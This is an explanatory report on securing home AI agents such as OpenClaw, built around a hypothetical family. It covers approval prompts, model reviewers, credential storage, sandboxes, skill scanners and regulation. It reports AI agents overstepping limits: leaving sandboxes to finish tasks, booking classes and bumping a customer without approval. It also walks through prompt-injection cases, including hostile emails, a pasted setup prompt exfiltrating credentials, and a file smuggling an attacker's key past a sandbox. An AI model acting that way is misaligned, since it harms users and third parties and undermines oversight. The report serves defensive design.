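In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) present ConLeash, a program that gives the user narrower choices. Nora could let the agent send attachments from one folder to one recipient. ConLeash would then permit similar emails without asking, but ask again if the agent chose another folder or recipient. Users can also set firm limits that no later approval can override, such as never sending files from a certain folder to outsiders.

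On a benchmark of 984 recorded sequences of agent actions, ConLeash allowed 98.3% of harmless actions without a prompt and caught 99.4% of those that went beyond earlier permission. On 50 real agent sessions, it caught 278 of 291 such actions, or 95.5%. When ConLeash catches an action, it often prompts the user, who can still approve it.

Li and colleagues also tested ConLeash with 16 people. They chose a lasting permission with limits 3.5 times as often as they chose an unlimited one in the ordinary system, and 15 of the 16 preferred ConLeash. This suggests that people will decide in advance if the choices are narrow enough, although Yan's participants mostly would not do so with broad categories. The group was very small, and the results don't show that people refuse harmful actions more often.

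### Letting a model review the actions

Model review has the best measured results, although most of them come from a company that sells it. In Claude Code's auto mode, a model checks each potentially risky action against the user's request. If the model blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent turns to the user. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its personal and team plans from 14 August 2026, so most of those users no longer start in the more restrictive mode that Arantic's guide describes.

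The reviewing model caught 89% of the planted commands in the experiment with testers. Adding the testers' judgment would have helped little, because they stopped only 6 commands that the model had let through. The model does less well on an agent's real mistakes. In tests that Anthropic published before the change, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far while trying to help. In those misses, it usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. It also blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, few enough that people have little reason to switch it off.

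In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs, three Claude models in auto mode each faced 720 prompt injection attacks, and none succeeded. But even without auto mode or any other safeguard, only 0.09% of the attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded on average. Nearly all of the resistance came from the models themselves, so the test provides little evidence of how much the reviewer would protect a weaker model.

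A model reviewer doesn't become less careful after 50 prompts, and it can work while Nora is at the dental practice. OpenClaw offers model review too, in its `workspace` mode, but none of these tests used OpenClaw, and the cases came mainly from coding. An agent that tidies a family's mailbox raises different questions, such as whether "clear out the junk" includes the school's newsletter. The reviewer also sends some decisions back to the operator, and in Yan's simulation the overreach got through at that step. The software would therefore be safer if it blocked irreversible actions instead of asking the operator to approve them.

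## How do people look after the passwords and keys they give an agent?

Many people reuse passwords, few change them promptly after a breach, and most of the leaked keys that researchers have tracked still worked years later. A thief who has copied a key can use it from another computer, so blocking the agent's dangerous actions won't stop the thief. Nora Pruitt's losses would depend mainly on what the key allows and when it stops working. Credential hygiene is the general term for how people create, store, limit, replace and withdraw passwords, keys and access tokens.

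### What the Pruitts' agent holds

On the first day, Nora gave the agent a model key, a Telegram token and access to the family's mail. If she logs it in to websites, its browser profile also stores those sessions. The family's saved passwords are on the same computer, where a malicious skill could access them on a default installation.

| Credential | What a thief could do with it | How Nora withdraws it |
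|---|---|---|
| Model key | Run up charges on her account | Delete the key on the model company's website and create a new one |
| Telegram bot token | Read messages to the bot, and write to the family as if from the agent | Request a new token from BotFather, Telegram's tool for managing bots |
| Mail access | Read the mail, perhaps send and delete it, and use password-reset links to take over other accounts | Remove the agent from the mail account's list of connected apps |
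| Browser session | Use a website as Nora, without her password or a second login step | Sign out of all devices on that website |
| Saved password | Log in to that site and any other where she used the same password | Change it on every one of those sites |

The Telegram token identifies the bot, not Nora, so the thief can't use it to send the agent orders from her account. But the thief could use it to pose as the agent and ask her for a password.

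Only the company that issued a credential can cancel it. If someone deletes a key from their home computer, any copy a thief has made will still work. Changing an email password may not cancel the agent's access either, depending on the email provider.

### Reused passwords and long-lived keys

The largest field study of password reuse, Florêncio and Herley's *A Large-Scale Study of Web Password Habits* (2007), recorded the password use of about half a million people over three months. The average person had about 25 accounts but only 6.5 passwords, and used each password on 3.9 sites. Password managers, which can create and remember a different password for each site, have become more common since then. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 32% of US adults said they used one, up from 20% in 2019.

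People are slow to react to a breach. Bhagavatula, Bauer and Kapadia (2020) studied passwords recorded on the computers of 249 volunteers, of whom 63 had an account on a site that announced a breach. Only a third of the 63 changed their password on that site, and 13% did so within three months. Most of the new passwords were no stronger than the old ones. The group was small, but the researchers observed what people did instead of asking them.

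GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked keys, has the longest record of them. It searches public code on GitHub and tests whether the secrets it finds still work. According to its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), nearly 70% of the secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2025, and more than 64% still worked a year later. So fewer than one in ten of those that worked in January 2025 stopped working over the next year. A key that isn't replaced soon after it leaks will probably stay valid for a long time.

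These figures come from a vendor and describe developers and companies, not households. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026) attributes the delay to the risk that replacing a key will break a working product. Nora has the same problem on a smaller scale, because her agent would stop until she entered the new key everywhere it was needed.

In *Keys on Doormats*, university researchers Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) report similar neglect on websites. They searched about ten million sites and found 1,748 working keys, including 181 for OpenAI and 186 for Telegram bots. The keys had been exposed for 12 months on average. Of the strings that looked like OpenAI keys, 18% worked, compared with 85% for Telegram tokens. Most of the OpenAI strings that failed had probably been real keys that someone had already withdrawn. The Telegram rate may be higher because people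 replace bot tokens less often, but Telegram's distinctive format also leads to fewer false matches.

Demir and colleagues then emailed the people responsible, with part of each key as proof. About half of the exposed keys were gone within two weeks. That is a much better response than breached passwords get, perhaps because the email named the exact key and page. However, Nora would be unlikely to receive such an email, because researchers can find a key on a public website, but nobody outside the house can see that a malicious skill has copied one from her disk.

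Keys for agents have started to appear in the same searches. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting them to outside services, and people often put the keys for those services in a configuration file. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites vendor data on 24,008 secrets found in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, of which 2,117, or about 9%, were valid. That 9% is a share of everything that looked like a secret, whereas GitGuardian's 64% is a share of keys that had definitely worked, so the lower figure doesn't mean that people replace agent keys faster than other keys.

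### Extra copies of a key

An agent can spread a key across several places, whereas a password manager keeps a password in one. Suppose the agent reports that it can't reach the calendar, and Nora pastes the calendar key into Telegram. The key is now in her Telegram history, in the agent's transcript on disk and in the text the software sends to the model company. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) lists other places a copy can end up, including messages to other agents and records of the agent's steps. Deleting the Telegram message doesn't remove the other copies.

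OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* describes automatic redaction that operators can't turn off, but warns that transcripts can contain pasted secrets. Redaction recognises common key formats, so it can miss a password that has no set format, such as a pet's name. Pogorelec reports that OpenClaw 2.0 also saves an unencrypted copy of part of the transcript in the browser profile so that the control page loads faster.

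Passwords and keys can also remain in an agent's memory. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenClaw often keeps raw keys and intermediate notes in unencrypted text files or databases, and that an attacker can trick the agent into reading them back. The paper doesn't measure how often this happens to real users.

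An agent can also pick up keys that nobody meant to give it. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, a guide for people who run coding agents, describes a session that reads a stored password file to save the user a step. It also warns that programs started by an agent inherit any keys the user has put in the command line's environment variables. These things can happen without an attacker, and they leave secrets where an attacker could get them.

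Skills can also copy a password or key in a less obvious way, by printing it. Developers often make a program print its settings while they test it. An ordinary program's output stays on the computer, but an agent's software passes it to the model as text. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 17,022 skills from the SkillsMP marketplace and ran the suspicious ones with dummy credentials. They found leaks in 520 skills (3.1%), 83 of which were malicious. Printed output of this kind accounted for 73.5% of the leaks caused by careless programming.

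*Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026), a later study, found fewer leaking skills. A program searched the code of roughly 48,700 skills and flagged 433 that seemed to print a credential, but a manual check confirmed only 22. The rest printed harmless things, such as the name of a key or a masked preview. Another 652 skills were flagged, and about 11% of a sample of them were real leaks. Together, these results suggest that around 90 skills, or 0.2%, leak credentials, not counting flagged skills that the researchers could not classify. The true rate is uncertain because the two studies used different collections and running a skill can reveal secrets that don't appear in its code. Either way, most skills don't leak keys, but someone who installs dozens has a reasonable chance of getting one that does.

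After Chen and colleagues reported the problems, developers fixed 91.6% of the cases in which a skill's own code contained a key. But keys removed from 107 original projects remained in more than 50 independent copies, so removing a leaked key from the original file is not a substitute for cancelling it.

Agents sometimes publish keys themselves. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found 572 strings resembling keys in posts and comments by 101 agents. The researchers found the strings by pattern matching and did not test them, so some may have been examples or fakes.

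### Does OpenClaw encrypt the keys it stores?

OpenClaw 2.0 introduced a secret store, but its contents are "not encrypted at rest", according to OpenClaw's release notes. The store is a database file that only the user account running OpenClaw can open. This restriction doesn't keep out an agent that runs commands directly on the computer, as OpenClaw's overview of secrets acknowledges.

The store's main benefit is keeping keys out of the conversation. When the agent needs a key, it can ask for it by name and give a reason. Nora types the key into a masked box on the control page or in a phone app, and the gateway saves it without sending it to the model. She has to use that box rather than reply in Telegram, where her answer would be an ordinary message.

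OpenClaw's *Shared secret store and egress proxy* describes two kinds of entry, protected secrets and agent-readable values. The control page never shows a protected secret again after the user saves it. The agent's commands receive an agent-readable value as plain text, and the agent can print it or send it elsewhere.

A command sometimes needs a protected key, for example to fetch data from a calendar service. For this, OpenClaw has an optional proxy that works as follows:

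1. Nora links the key to the exact web address of the calendar service.
2. The agent's command receives an encrypted placeholder instead of the key.
3. The command sends its request, with the placeholder, through the proxy.
4. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key if the request is going to the linked address, and refuses the request if it isn't.

If a hostile email causes the agent to send the placeholder to an attacker, the attacker can't use it. But the proxy is off by default, and turning it on takes typed commands and a restart. It also works only for commands that the gateway runs directly on the computer. OpenClaw's sandbox would stop the agent from opening the database file, but commands inside it get neither the key nor the placeholder, so Nora can't use the proxy for them.

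Even with every protection turned on, an attacker may be able to misuse an account without its key. For example, a hostile email could trick an agent with access to the mail account into forwarding a private message. OpenClaw also notes that a permitted website could send the key back in its reply, where the agent could read it.

Using the store is also voluntary. An earlier version of the OpenClaw documentation states that "Plaintext still works" and that operators choose the safer method separately for each credential. If Nora moves a key into the store, an old copy in a settings file stays readable until something removes it. OpenClaw's *Secrets runtime model* therefore treats the move as complete only when a scan finds no plain-text leftovers. If she deletes an entry from the store, OpenClaw can keep the record for another 30 days.

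Some other agents keep keys outside the sandbox and add them to requests as they leave. Hermes, a personal agent from Nous Research, can do this, although Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* notes that Hermes's main program still reads model keys from a plain settings file. NVIDIA's *How do I keep an AI coding agent from leaking my API* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in its NemoClaw product. This design protects keys better when someone has persuaded the agent to search for them, because the sandbox contains no real keys. It depends on the agent staying inside the sandbox.

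### Restricting what a key can do

Many mail companies let a program connect through OAuth, a standard for granting limited access without handing over a password. The company shows Nora which permissions the agent is requesting, and once she approves them, it issues a token that works only for those permissions. Her agent only needs to read the school's emails, so read-only access is enough. A thief with that token couldn't delete the family's mail or send messages in Nora's name. Auth0, which sells login services, recommends such tokens in its advice on securing Moltbot.

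A thief with read-only access to a family mailbox can still take over other accounts. The thief can request a new password for a shopping account, for example, and use the reset link when it arrives. To prevent this, Nora has to limit which mail the agent can see. She could create a separate mailbox for the agent and set a rule in the family account that forwards only messages from the school's address.

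Services don't always give users fine control over an agent's access. *Agent Authenticator* cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, the connectors that link agents to services. Of these, 88% needed a credential, 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth. Some services also let users restrict a fixed key, but the key usually works until someone cancels it.

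Restrictions on a token apply to the whole agent, not to each skill. Auth0 points out that a calendar skill and a malicious skill could read the same stored tokens in OpenClaw. A read-only mail token limits what both can do, but the calendar skill can still read mail it doesn't need.

### Tokens that expire

An OAuth access token often lasts about an hour. The agent also holds a refresh token, which it automatically exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires, so this works even for people who never replace a key. A fixed key left in an old transcript could work for years, but an expired token left there is harmless.

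Token expiry gives much less protection if a thief copies the agent's whole folder. OpenClaw keeps access and refresh tokens for MCP connections in the same database, according to its storage page. A thief with the refresh token may be able to keep getting new access tokens until Nora removes the agent's access at the service. Short-lived tokens therefore help mainly when one token leaks by accident.

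### The operating system's key store

Operating systems have encrypted storage for secrets. AGNTCY, an open-source agent project, lists Keychain on Apple devices, DPAPI on Windows and Secret Service on Linux. The system typically unlocks the storage when the user logs in, then gives secrets to permitted programs. Someone who steals the disk or finds an old backup gets only encrypted data.

A home agent has to start by itself after a power cut, with nobody there to type a password. DrQp's *Devcontainer secret storage and the keyring tradeoff* describes how this small software project gave its Linux key store an empty password so that it could start unattended, which means the key store saves everything unencrypted. Encrypting the whole disk can also protect secrets on a stolen computer, but not if the disk unlocks itself when the thief switches the computer on.

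Encryption doesn't help when the agent can request the key. The software has to decrypt a key to use it, so someone who controls the agent's commands can often get the decrypted key too. Turso, a database company that describes an encrypted vault for agents, concedes that a command able to read a secret "can always leak it on purpose". Rekt News, a site about cryptocurrency thefts, reports that a researcher got a user's private key from an agent in five minutes by sending an email. The short report doesn't say how the agent stored the key, but encrypting the file would not have prevented the theft if the agent could open it.

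### A separate account for the agent

Nora can create a new user account on the hall computer and run OpenClaw under it. With ordinary file permissions, the agent then can't open the tax returns in the family's folders or the passwords saved in their browsers. It also doesn't inherit keys from Nora's command line. The operating system enforces these limits even if the agent obeys a hostile email, but a flaw in the system or an administrator password the agent can find could undo them.

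Using a new account also makes Nora more likely to create a key for the agent alone. The setup in version 2.0 looks for existing AI access, which it is less likely to find in a new account. In her usual account, it might find a key that another program already uses, and she couldn't later cancel that key without breaking the other program.

The agent's own keys remain exposed because the agent runs under the account that holds the key files. The separation also disappears if Nora signs in to her usual Google or Apple account from the new account. In its advice for agents that colleagues share, OpenClaw warns against mixing identities this way.

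### A prepaid spending limit

A thief who steals the model key can run up charges but can't use it to read the family's email. Suppose, for illustration, that a thief uses $50 of work a day, the model company charges Nora's card automatically, and she notices on her card statement 20 days later. She could owe $1,000. If she had paid $20 in advance and turned off automatic top-ups, she would lose at most $20. A budget alert is weaker than a prepaid balance because it doesn't stop the spending and somebody has to read it.

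A prepaid balance also limits costs when no key has leaked. Zheng and colleagues describe an experiment by Dong and colleagues in which a malicious skill trapped OpenClaw in repeated checks and multiplied its token use six to seven times. The agent was using its own key legitimately, so cancelling the key would have stopped the charges only after someone noticed. However, the agent stops when a prepaid balance runs out, and Nora might miss an email about the school trip.

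### One leaked mail credential

Suppose Nora connected the agent to the family mailbox with an app password, a fixed password that a mail company issues for one program. A badly written skill prints the password, which ends up in the transcript. A week later, the agent follows instructions in a hostile email and sends its recent technical output to a stranger.

The stranger can now read the family's email. They search it for accounts at shops and banks, request new passwords, and delete the warning emails before Nora sees them. She finds out when a shop charges her card for a phone she didn't order. She then has to cancel the app password and check every account connected to that mailbox, and she may not remember them all.

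With the limits in place, the agent has its own mailbox, which receives only messages forwarded from the school's address. Its token is read-only and lasts an hour. The hostile email probably never reaches the agent, unless the sender impersonates the school. If it arrives a week after the leak, the token in the transcript will have expired. Even a thief who got the token within the hour would see only school messages. Those could include a child's name and timetable, but the bank's reset links go to the family mailbox, which the agent can't open.

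A malicious skill that copied OpenClaw's whole folder would do more damage. The thief could use the refresh token to keep reading the school's messages, spend the rest of the $20, and write to the family on Telegram as the agent. The separate user account would still protect the tax returns and the passwords saved in the family's browsers. Nora would have to cancel the mail access, the model key and the Telegram token, but she wouldn't have to change every password the family uses.

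## Which protections must be on by default?

Nora Pruitt could set up a read-only mail token and a separate user account for her agent, but most people in her position never will. What protects her is mostly what the developers switched on. They can't switch on everything, because people remove a protection that keeps getting in the way. Four questions help to decide what belongs in a fresh installation:

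1. Would the operator notice if the protection were missing?
2. Could the operator judge the risk if the software asked?
3. Can someone undo the harm afterwards?
4. Does the protection block ordinary use so often that people will remove it?

A protection should be on by default if the operator wouldn't notice it was missing and couldn't judge the risk, and if nobody could undo the harm. Operators won't look for a protection they don't know is missing, an approval prompt doesn't help someone who can't judge the risk, and finding out later doesn't help if the harm can't be undone. Whether the harm can be undone also determines whether the protection can stay on permanently or needs a way to loosen it. Protections that cost a household money or take a lot of effort are better left optional.

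The table ranks nine protections by how much Nora could lose without each one. The order is a judgement, since nobody has compared the protections in homes.

| Rank | Protection | Absence noticed? | Risk judged when asked? | Harm reversible? | Blocks ordinary use? | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sandbox with limited folders and network access | No | Rarely | Often not | Sometimes | On, removable |
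| 2 | Loopback bind with a generated login | No | Rarely | Often not | Only remote access | Login always on, bind removable |
| 3 | Pairing | No | Usually | Often not | Rarely | Always on |
| 4 | Restricted credentials | No | Partly | Often not | Sometimes | On, removable |
| 5 | Backups and undo | After a loss | Rarely | Only with this protection | Almost never | Undo always on, off-site backup optional |
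| 6 | Automatic security updates | No | Rarely | Often not | Occasionally | On, removable |
| 7 | Screening of skills | No | Rarely | Often not | Depends on the scanner | On, removable for one skill at a time |
| 8 | Spending limit | When the bill comes | Yes | Sometimes | If set too low | On, adjustable |
| 9 | Log of the agent's actions | After an incident | Partly | Does not apply | No | On, removable |

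### Always on

A generated login adds almost no work for Nora. The software creates a long random token during setup, and she needs it only when she connects a new device. The software should choose the token because people choose weak ones, and OpenClaw once accepted a single letter as a token. No ordinary task needs a gateway without a login, so there is no reason to offer a setting that turns the login off.

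Nora has to answer one pairing request for each new person or device. She can answer it well because she knows, for example, whether her husband has just bought a phone. Pairing is inconvenient for people who want an agent that answers anyone, such as a shop owner who takes questions from customers. They would need a second agent with its own gateway and no access to private accounts.

With undo, the agent can still act freely, but the software moves deleted files to a holding folder, copies a file before changing it, and archives emails instead of deleting them. Claude Cowork already has a folder setting that lets the agent read and write but not delete, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. An agent with that setting could still overwrite a tax return with nonsense, so the software also needs to keep earlier versions. Undo takes up disk space and reduces privacy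 somewhat, because files the family wanted gone stay in the holding folder until a person empties it, which the agent must not be able to do.

Backups and undo features on a user's computer can't reverse what an agent does on other people's systems. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes an AI assistant that reserved gym classes outside the permitted period and took another customer off a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the agent could not reverse it.

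### On, with a way to remove them

Nora's gateway should bind to loopback by default, because she wouldn't notice if it accepted connections from the whole internet. Some operators need to reach the gateway from another machine, so they must be able to turn this setting off.

With restricted credentials, the agent first requests read-only access to the mail. It doesn't request permission to send until Nora asks it to reply to something. This adds a second consent screen and a short delay.

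Money is the risk Nora can judge best, so the setup should suggest a low spending limit and let her change it. It should also direct her to use a prepaid balance at the model company, which limits a thief's spending too. When the balance gets low, the gateway can send her a fixed Telegram message without using the model, so the agent doesn't stop without warning.

Agents should install security fixes automatically by default, because few people notice a missing fix or can judge how urgent it is. One such fix closed the January 2026 flaw, which attackers could exploit even with a loopback bind. The default should cover only security fixes and let the operator postpone them, because new versions can break a working agent and OpenClaw has released them every few days. Developers would have to release fixes separately from new features, which is extra work for a small project. Automatic updates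 also carry a risk, because an attacker who took over the release process could reach every home at once.

A log shows which emails the agent moved, which commands it ran and where it sent data. Without one, Nora can't tell which keys to replace after a leak. But a detailed log of the family's mail is worth stealing, so it should record actions but not the contents of messages, and old entries should expire. The agent should not be able to edit the log. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from four other countries, recommends isolating agents so that they have no write access to logs.

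### Optional

An off-site backup also protects the family's files from fire and burglary, but it costs money, and someone has to choose a company to trust with the files. A computer used only for the agent gives stronger separation than a sandbox but requires a second machine. Full transcripts help an expert trace an attack, but they also store secrets. Most households can do without these three measures if the other protections work.

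### What a sandbox achieves

The sandbox ranks first because it limits the damage from a hostile email, a bad skill or the agent's own mistake, and Nora doesn't have to work out which one she is facing.

The sandbox has to restrict both file and network access. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that an agent with open network access could send out any secret file it can read, while an agent with open file access could escape the sandbox and gain network access. The Pruitts' agent needs one working folder and a short list of addresses, such as those of the mail and calendar companies. The gateway can contact Telegram and the model company from outside the sandbox.

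When Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, permission prompts fell by 84%. At that rate, an agent that used to ask 50 times a day would ask 8 times. Anthropic reported this figure itself, without saying how many users or sessions it covers, and the tool's users are mostly developers. The figure also measures interruptions rather than prevented harm. In Yan's simulated day, people who saw fewer prompts didn't answer them any better, so the safety benefit has to come from what the sandbox blocks without asking.

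The sandbox behind the 84% figure was also looser than the one Nora needs. It blocked network access by default and limited where the agent could write, but it let the agent read files elsewhere, so her agent could still have read the tax returns. Claude Cowork, which Anthropic built for people who don't program, is stricter. It runs commands in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, which can access only the folder the user selected and the product's own settings folder. Anthropic reasoned that someone who can't read a command can't sensibly approve an exception to the rules, so the boundary should always be on.

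An exercise inside Anthropic in February 2026 shows why a resistant model isn't enough. A researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt and persuaded them to run it in Claude Code. The prompt's routine setup steps included an instruction to read stored cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from its own user, so it had little reason to refuse. A file limit would have kept Claude from reading the credentials, and a network limit would have stopped the upload. Nora takes the same risk whenever she pastes setup instructions from a forum into her agent.

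Attackers can also keep trying, since anyone can send a family a hundred emails. On a prompt injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, but the success rate rose to 5% to 6% when attackers had 100 attempts and adapted them to the model's responses.

Sandboxes can also fail while working as designed. Claude Cowork's sandbox limited network access but had to allow connections to Anthropic's servers. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's key for those servers. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. Anthropic then changed the software to reject any key except the session's own. Nora's agent has a similar gap if it can send mail, because it could send a tax return to anyone through its approved connection to the mail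 company. A network limit therefore needs a limit on recipients as well.

Other failures come from configuration. GCVE's *CVE-2026-32046* (2026) records that OpenClaw versions before 2026.2.21 ran the agent's browser with the browser's own sandbox switched off, so an attacker who exploited a browser flaw had one fewer barrier to get past. The entry lists no known exploitation. Agents also sometimes leave a sandbox without an attacker's involvement, and Anthropic has seen Claude models do this to finish a task.

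In Anthropic's products, the established isolation software worked, but the network filter that the company had newly written failed. That is one company's experience, but it suggests that agent developers should use the isolation that operating systems already provide. Claude Code's sandbox, whose code is public, does this on macOS and Linux. A similar design could spare Nora from installing Docker.

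The main drawback of a sandbox is upkeep. Anthropic has called sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because someone has to configure it for each new capability. A sandbox can also fail. The first version of Cowork ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, so users could do nothing when the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the part that handles conversation with the user outside and kept command execution inside. The agent on the hall computer should also be able to explain a fault while its commands stay blocked, because otherwise the quickest repair is to turn the sandbox off.

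### Can scanners decide which skills are safe?

Scanners can screen out most known malicious skills, but a default that relies on only one will miss some. The three scanners compared in *ClawHub Security Signals* rarely flagged the same skills, and all three flagged only 468 of 67,453.

VirusTotal, one of the three scanners, combines many antivirus programs. It flagged 72.8% of the 206 skills that ClawHub's final review judged malicious. SkillSpector, which looks for risky instructions and permissions, flagged only 6.8% of those, but 75.3% of the 25,504 skills judged suspicious. A language model did the final review after seeing the scanners' results, so these percentages aren't accuracy rates. The research team came from the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector.

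The two categories need different defaults. Skills labeled malicious make up 0.3% of the collection, so blocking them inconveniences hardly anyone. Skills labeled suspicious make up 38%, and operators would soon learn to ignore a warning that appeared on so many.

*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested six detectors on skills already labelled malicious or harmless. The best detector in use at any public skill collection missed 4.9% of the malicious skills and flagged 17.8% of the harmless ones. Another detector, skill-vetter, which no collection used, missed 7.0% and flagged 6.3%.

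Suppose a collection has 10,000 skills and 100 of them are malicious, close to the share that Zhao and colleagues confirmed on ClawHub. The first detector would block about 95 malicious skills and 1,762 harmless ones, so only about one blocked skill in 20 would be malicious. But only about 5 of the 8,143 skills that passed would be malicious, which would cut Nora's risk per skill from 1% to about 0.06%. With skill-vetter, the risk would be about 0.08%, but only 624 harmless skills would be blocked. Skill-vetter is the better choice for a household because people are less likely to switch off a detector that rarely blocks harmless skills.

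Results in real use could be much worse, because researchers built most of the malicious skills in the test, and attackers can check a new skill against a public scanner before uploading it. On malicious skills collected from public sites, a detector from the Chinese company Tencent scored 0.79 with one language model and 0.16 with another (1 means no misses and no false alarms). Zheng and colleagues cite a benchmark by Hossain and colleagues in which some simpler methods missed up to 89% of malicious skills.

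A reasonable default is to block skills judged malicious and run suspicious ones in the sandbox without credentials. Nora then doesn't have to interpret the scanners' disagreement. If she trusts a blocked skill, she can allow it at the computer without turning off screening for the rest.

### What should the agent still ask?

A question is useful when the operator knows something the software doesn't, the action is rare, and a mistake would be hard to reverse. For a home agent, that leaves a short list:

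- spending money
- sending a message or file to a new recipient, or posting something publicly
- deleting or changing something that the undo system can't restore, including other people's bookings
- gaining access to another folder, account or person's messages

The recipient check would be new for OpenClaw. According to its documentation, agents with the messaging tool can by default send messages across conversations and chat services. The check relies on Nora because she knows whether the school has a new secretary, information the software lacks.

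An agent should be blocked from some actions by default, without asking the operator for approval. One is sending out a stored key, which the operator almost never wants but may approve when tired. Anthropic has a rule of this kind in Claude Code's auto mode, where the reviewing model should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside party. A user who wants to send them anyway has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

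The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly recommend human approval for actions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as deleting records, resetting systems or sending outgoing network traffic. They add that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. Approving every outgoing connection would be unworkable for an agent that checks mail all day, so a home agent needs a list of permitted addresses instead.

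If the agent asks for approval and gets no answer, the request should expire and count as a refusal, and the agent should continue with its other work. If Nora is with a patient when the agent asks to buy a bus ticket, she loses a few hours, but the agent doesn't spend her money without her approval.

A second model can review actions that are neither clearly harmless nor on the short list. The evaluation by Trajectory Labs suggests that this can help a model with weaker resistance to attacks. With full access and no reviewer, 19.03% of attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, compared with 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic reviewer on. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, commissioned the test, which left out some protections that OpenAI builds into its own browser tools.

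### Is a locked-down agent still useful?

One objection to restrictive defaults is that people install an agent because it can reach everything, so they will either find a restricted one useless or soon remove the restrictions. Wang and colleagues describe the same dilemma in the agent systems they reviewed. Starting with open access lets a system run smoothly but makes incidents more likely, and the restrictions that would keep it safe get in the way.

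People do loosen limits. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run some shell commands without asking, and that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. Wang and colleagues point out that "always allow" only widens an agent's access, and they found no deployed system with a principled way to narrow it again.

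The best reply is to offer a safe way to do what the person wants at the moment a protection stops them.

| What the operator wants | Risky shortcut | Safer route |
|---|---|---|
| Open the control page from work | Open a port on the router | Join the phone and the computer in a private network |
| Let the agent use another folder | Turn off the sandbox | Add that folder, without permission to delete |
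| Have the agent answer emails | Let it send anything to anyone | Let it write drafts that a person sends |
| Stop repeated questions | Allow everything | Allow one kind of action for one recipient |
| Try an unfamiliar skill | Give it the real accounts | Run it in the sandbox with made-up data |

For remote access, Nora could install a private-network program such as Tailscale on her phone and the hall computer and sign in on both. Tailscale then encrypts the connection between them and passes it to the gateway locally. The gateway stays bound to loopback, and strangers on the internet find no open port. Nora has to depend on another company and account, but this is far safer than opening a port on her router. OpenClaw could offer to set it up whenever someone tries to bind the gateway beyond loopback.

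A safe route doesn't have to attract everyone to be worthwhile. In the earlier example of 1,000 households, a strict default led to 55 harmed households if all 500 that it blocked used a dangerous workaround, compared with 46 when the protection was off by default. Now let *x* of those 500 take a safe route that keeps their risk at 1%, while the rest still face a risk of 10%. Counting the 5 harmed among households that keep the protection, the total is

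5 + 0.01*x* + 0.10(500 − *x*) = 55 − 0.09*x*.

This falls below 46 once *x* is greater than 100, so fewer households come to harm under the strict default if just over a fifth of the people it blocks take the safe route. If 400 take it, 19 households come to harm. The rates are invented, as before, but the result shows how much a good alternative can reduce harm.

Having a safe alternative isn't enough, as the Home Assistant users who ignored virtual private networks showed. The alternative has to be easier than the unsafe shortcut. No study has tested whether offering it at the right point would persuade people who run agents to use it.

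The objection is right about some tasks. A person who wants an agent to manage the whole computer does need to give it full access. They should be able to grant that access at the computer, in a step that explains what the agent will be able to reach. The permission could then expire after a few weeks, which would supply the narrowing that Wang and colleagues found missing. The agent must not be able to take this step itself, or one hostile email could get it to remove every limit. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend prohibiting agents from changing their own privileges.

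### What do laws and official guidance require?

No law yet requires OpenClaw's developers to ship a sandbox. The United Kingdom's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022, which has applied since 29 April 2024, binds manufacturers, importers and distributors of consumer products that connect to a network. A product's password must be unique to that product or chosen by the user, and the manufacturer must explain how to report a flaw and how long it will provide security updates. These rules would have banned the shared factory passwords that Mirai exploited. But they don't cover software that someone downloads, and they exempt ordinary desktop and laptop computers. They would probably apply to a company that sold a small home device with an agent already installed, but they wouldn't require a sandbox or automatic updates.

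The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes much further and covers software sold on its own. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, and most other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Products will then need a secure default configuration and protection against unauthorised access, where the manufacturer's risk assessment shows they apply. Where automatic security updates are suitable, they must be on by default with an easy way to opt out. The Act also provides for recording relevant activity with an opt-out, so a manufacturer couldn't prevent users from turning off a home agent's log.

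The manufacturer's duties don't apply to open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A project that publishes its code free of charge can still count as commercial if it makes money in other ways. The Act has a separate category, the open-source steward, for organisations that give lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use. A steward must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but it doesn't have to meet the full product requirements and can't be fined under the Act. The OpenClaw Foundation might qualify, depending on how it operates and earns money. A company that sells a product built on OpenClaw in the EU would have the full duties of a manufacturer. Nora has no duties under the Act, but it may not protect her if she downloads a non-commercial version.

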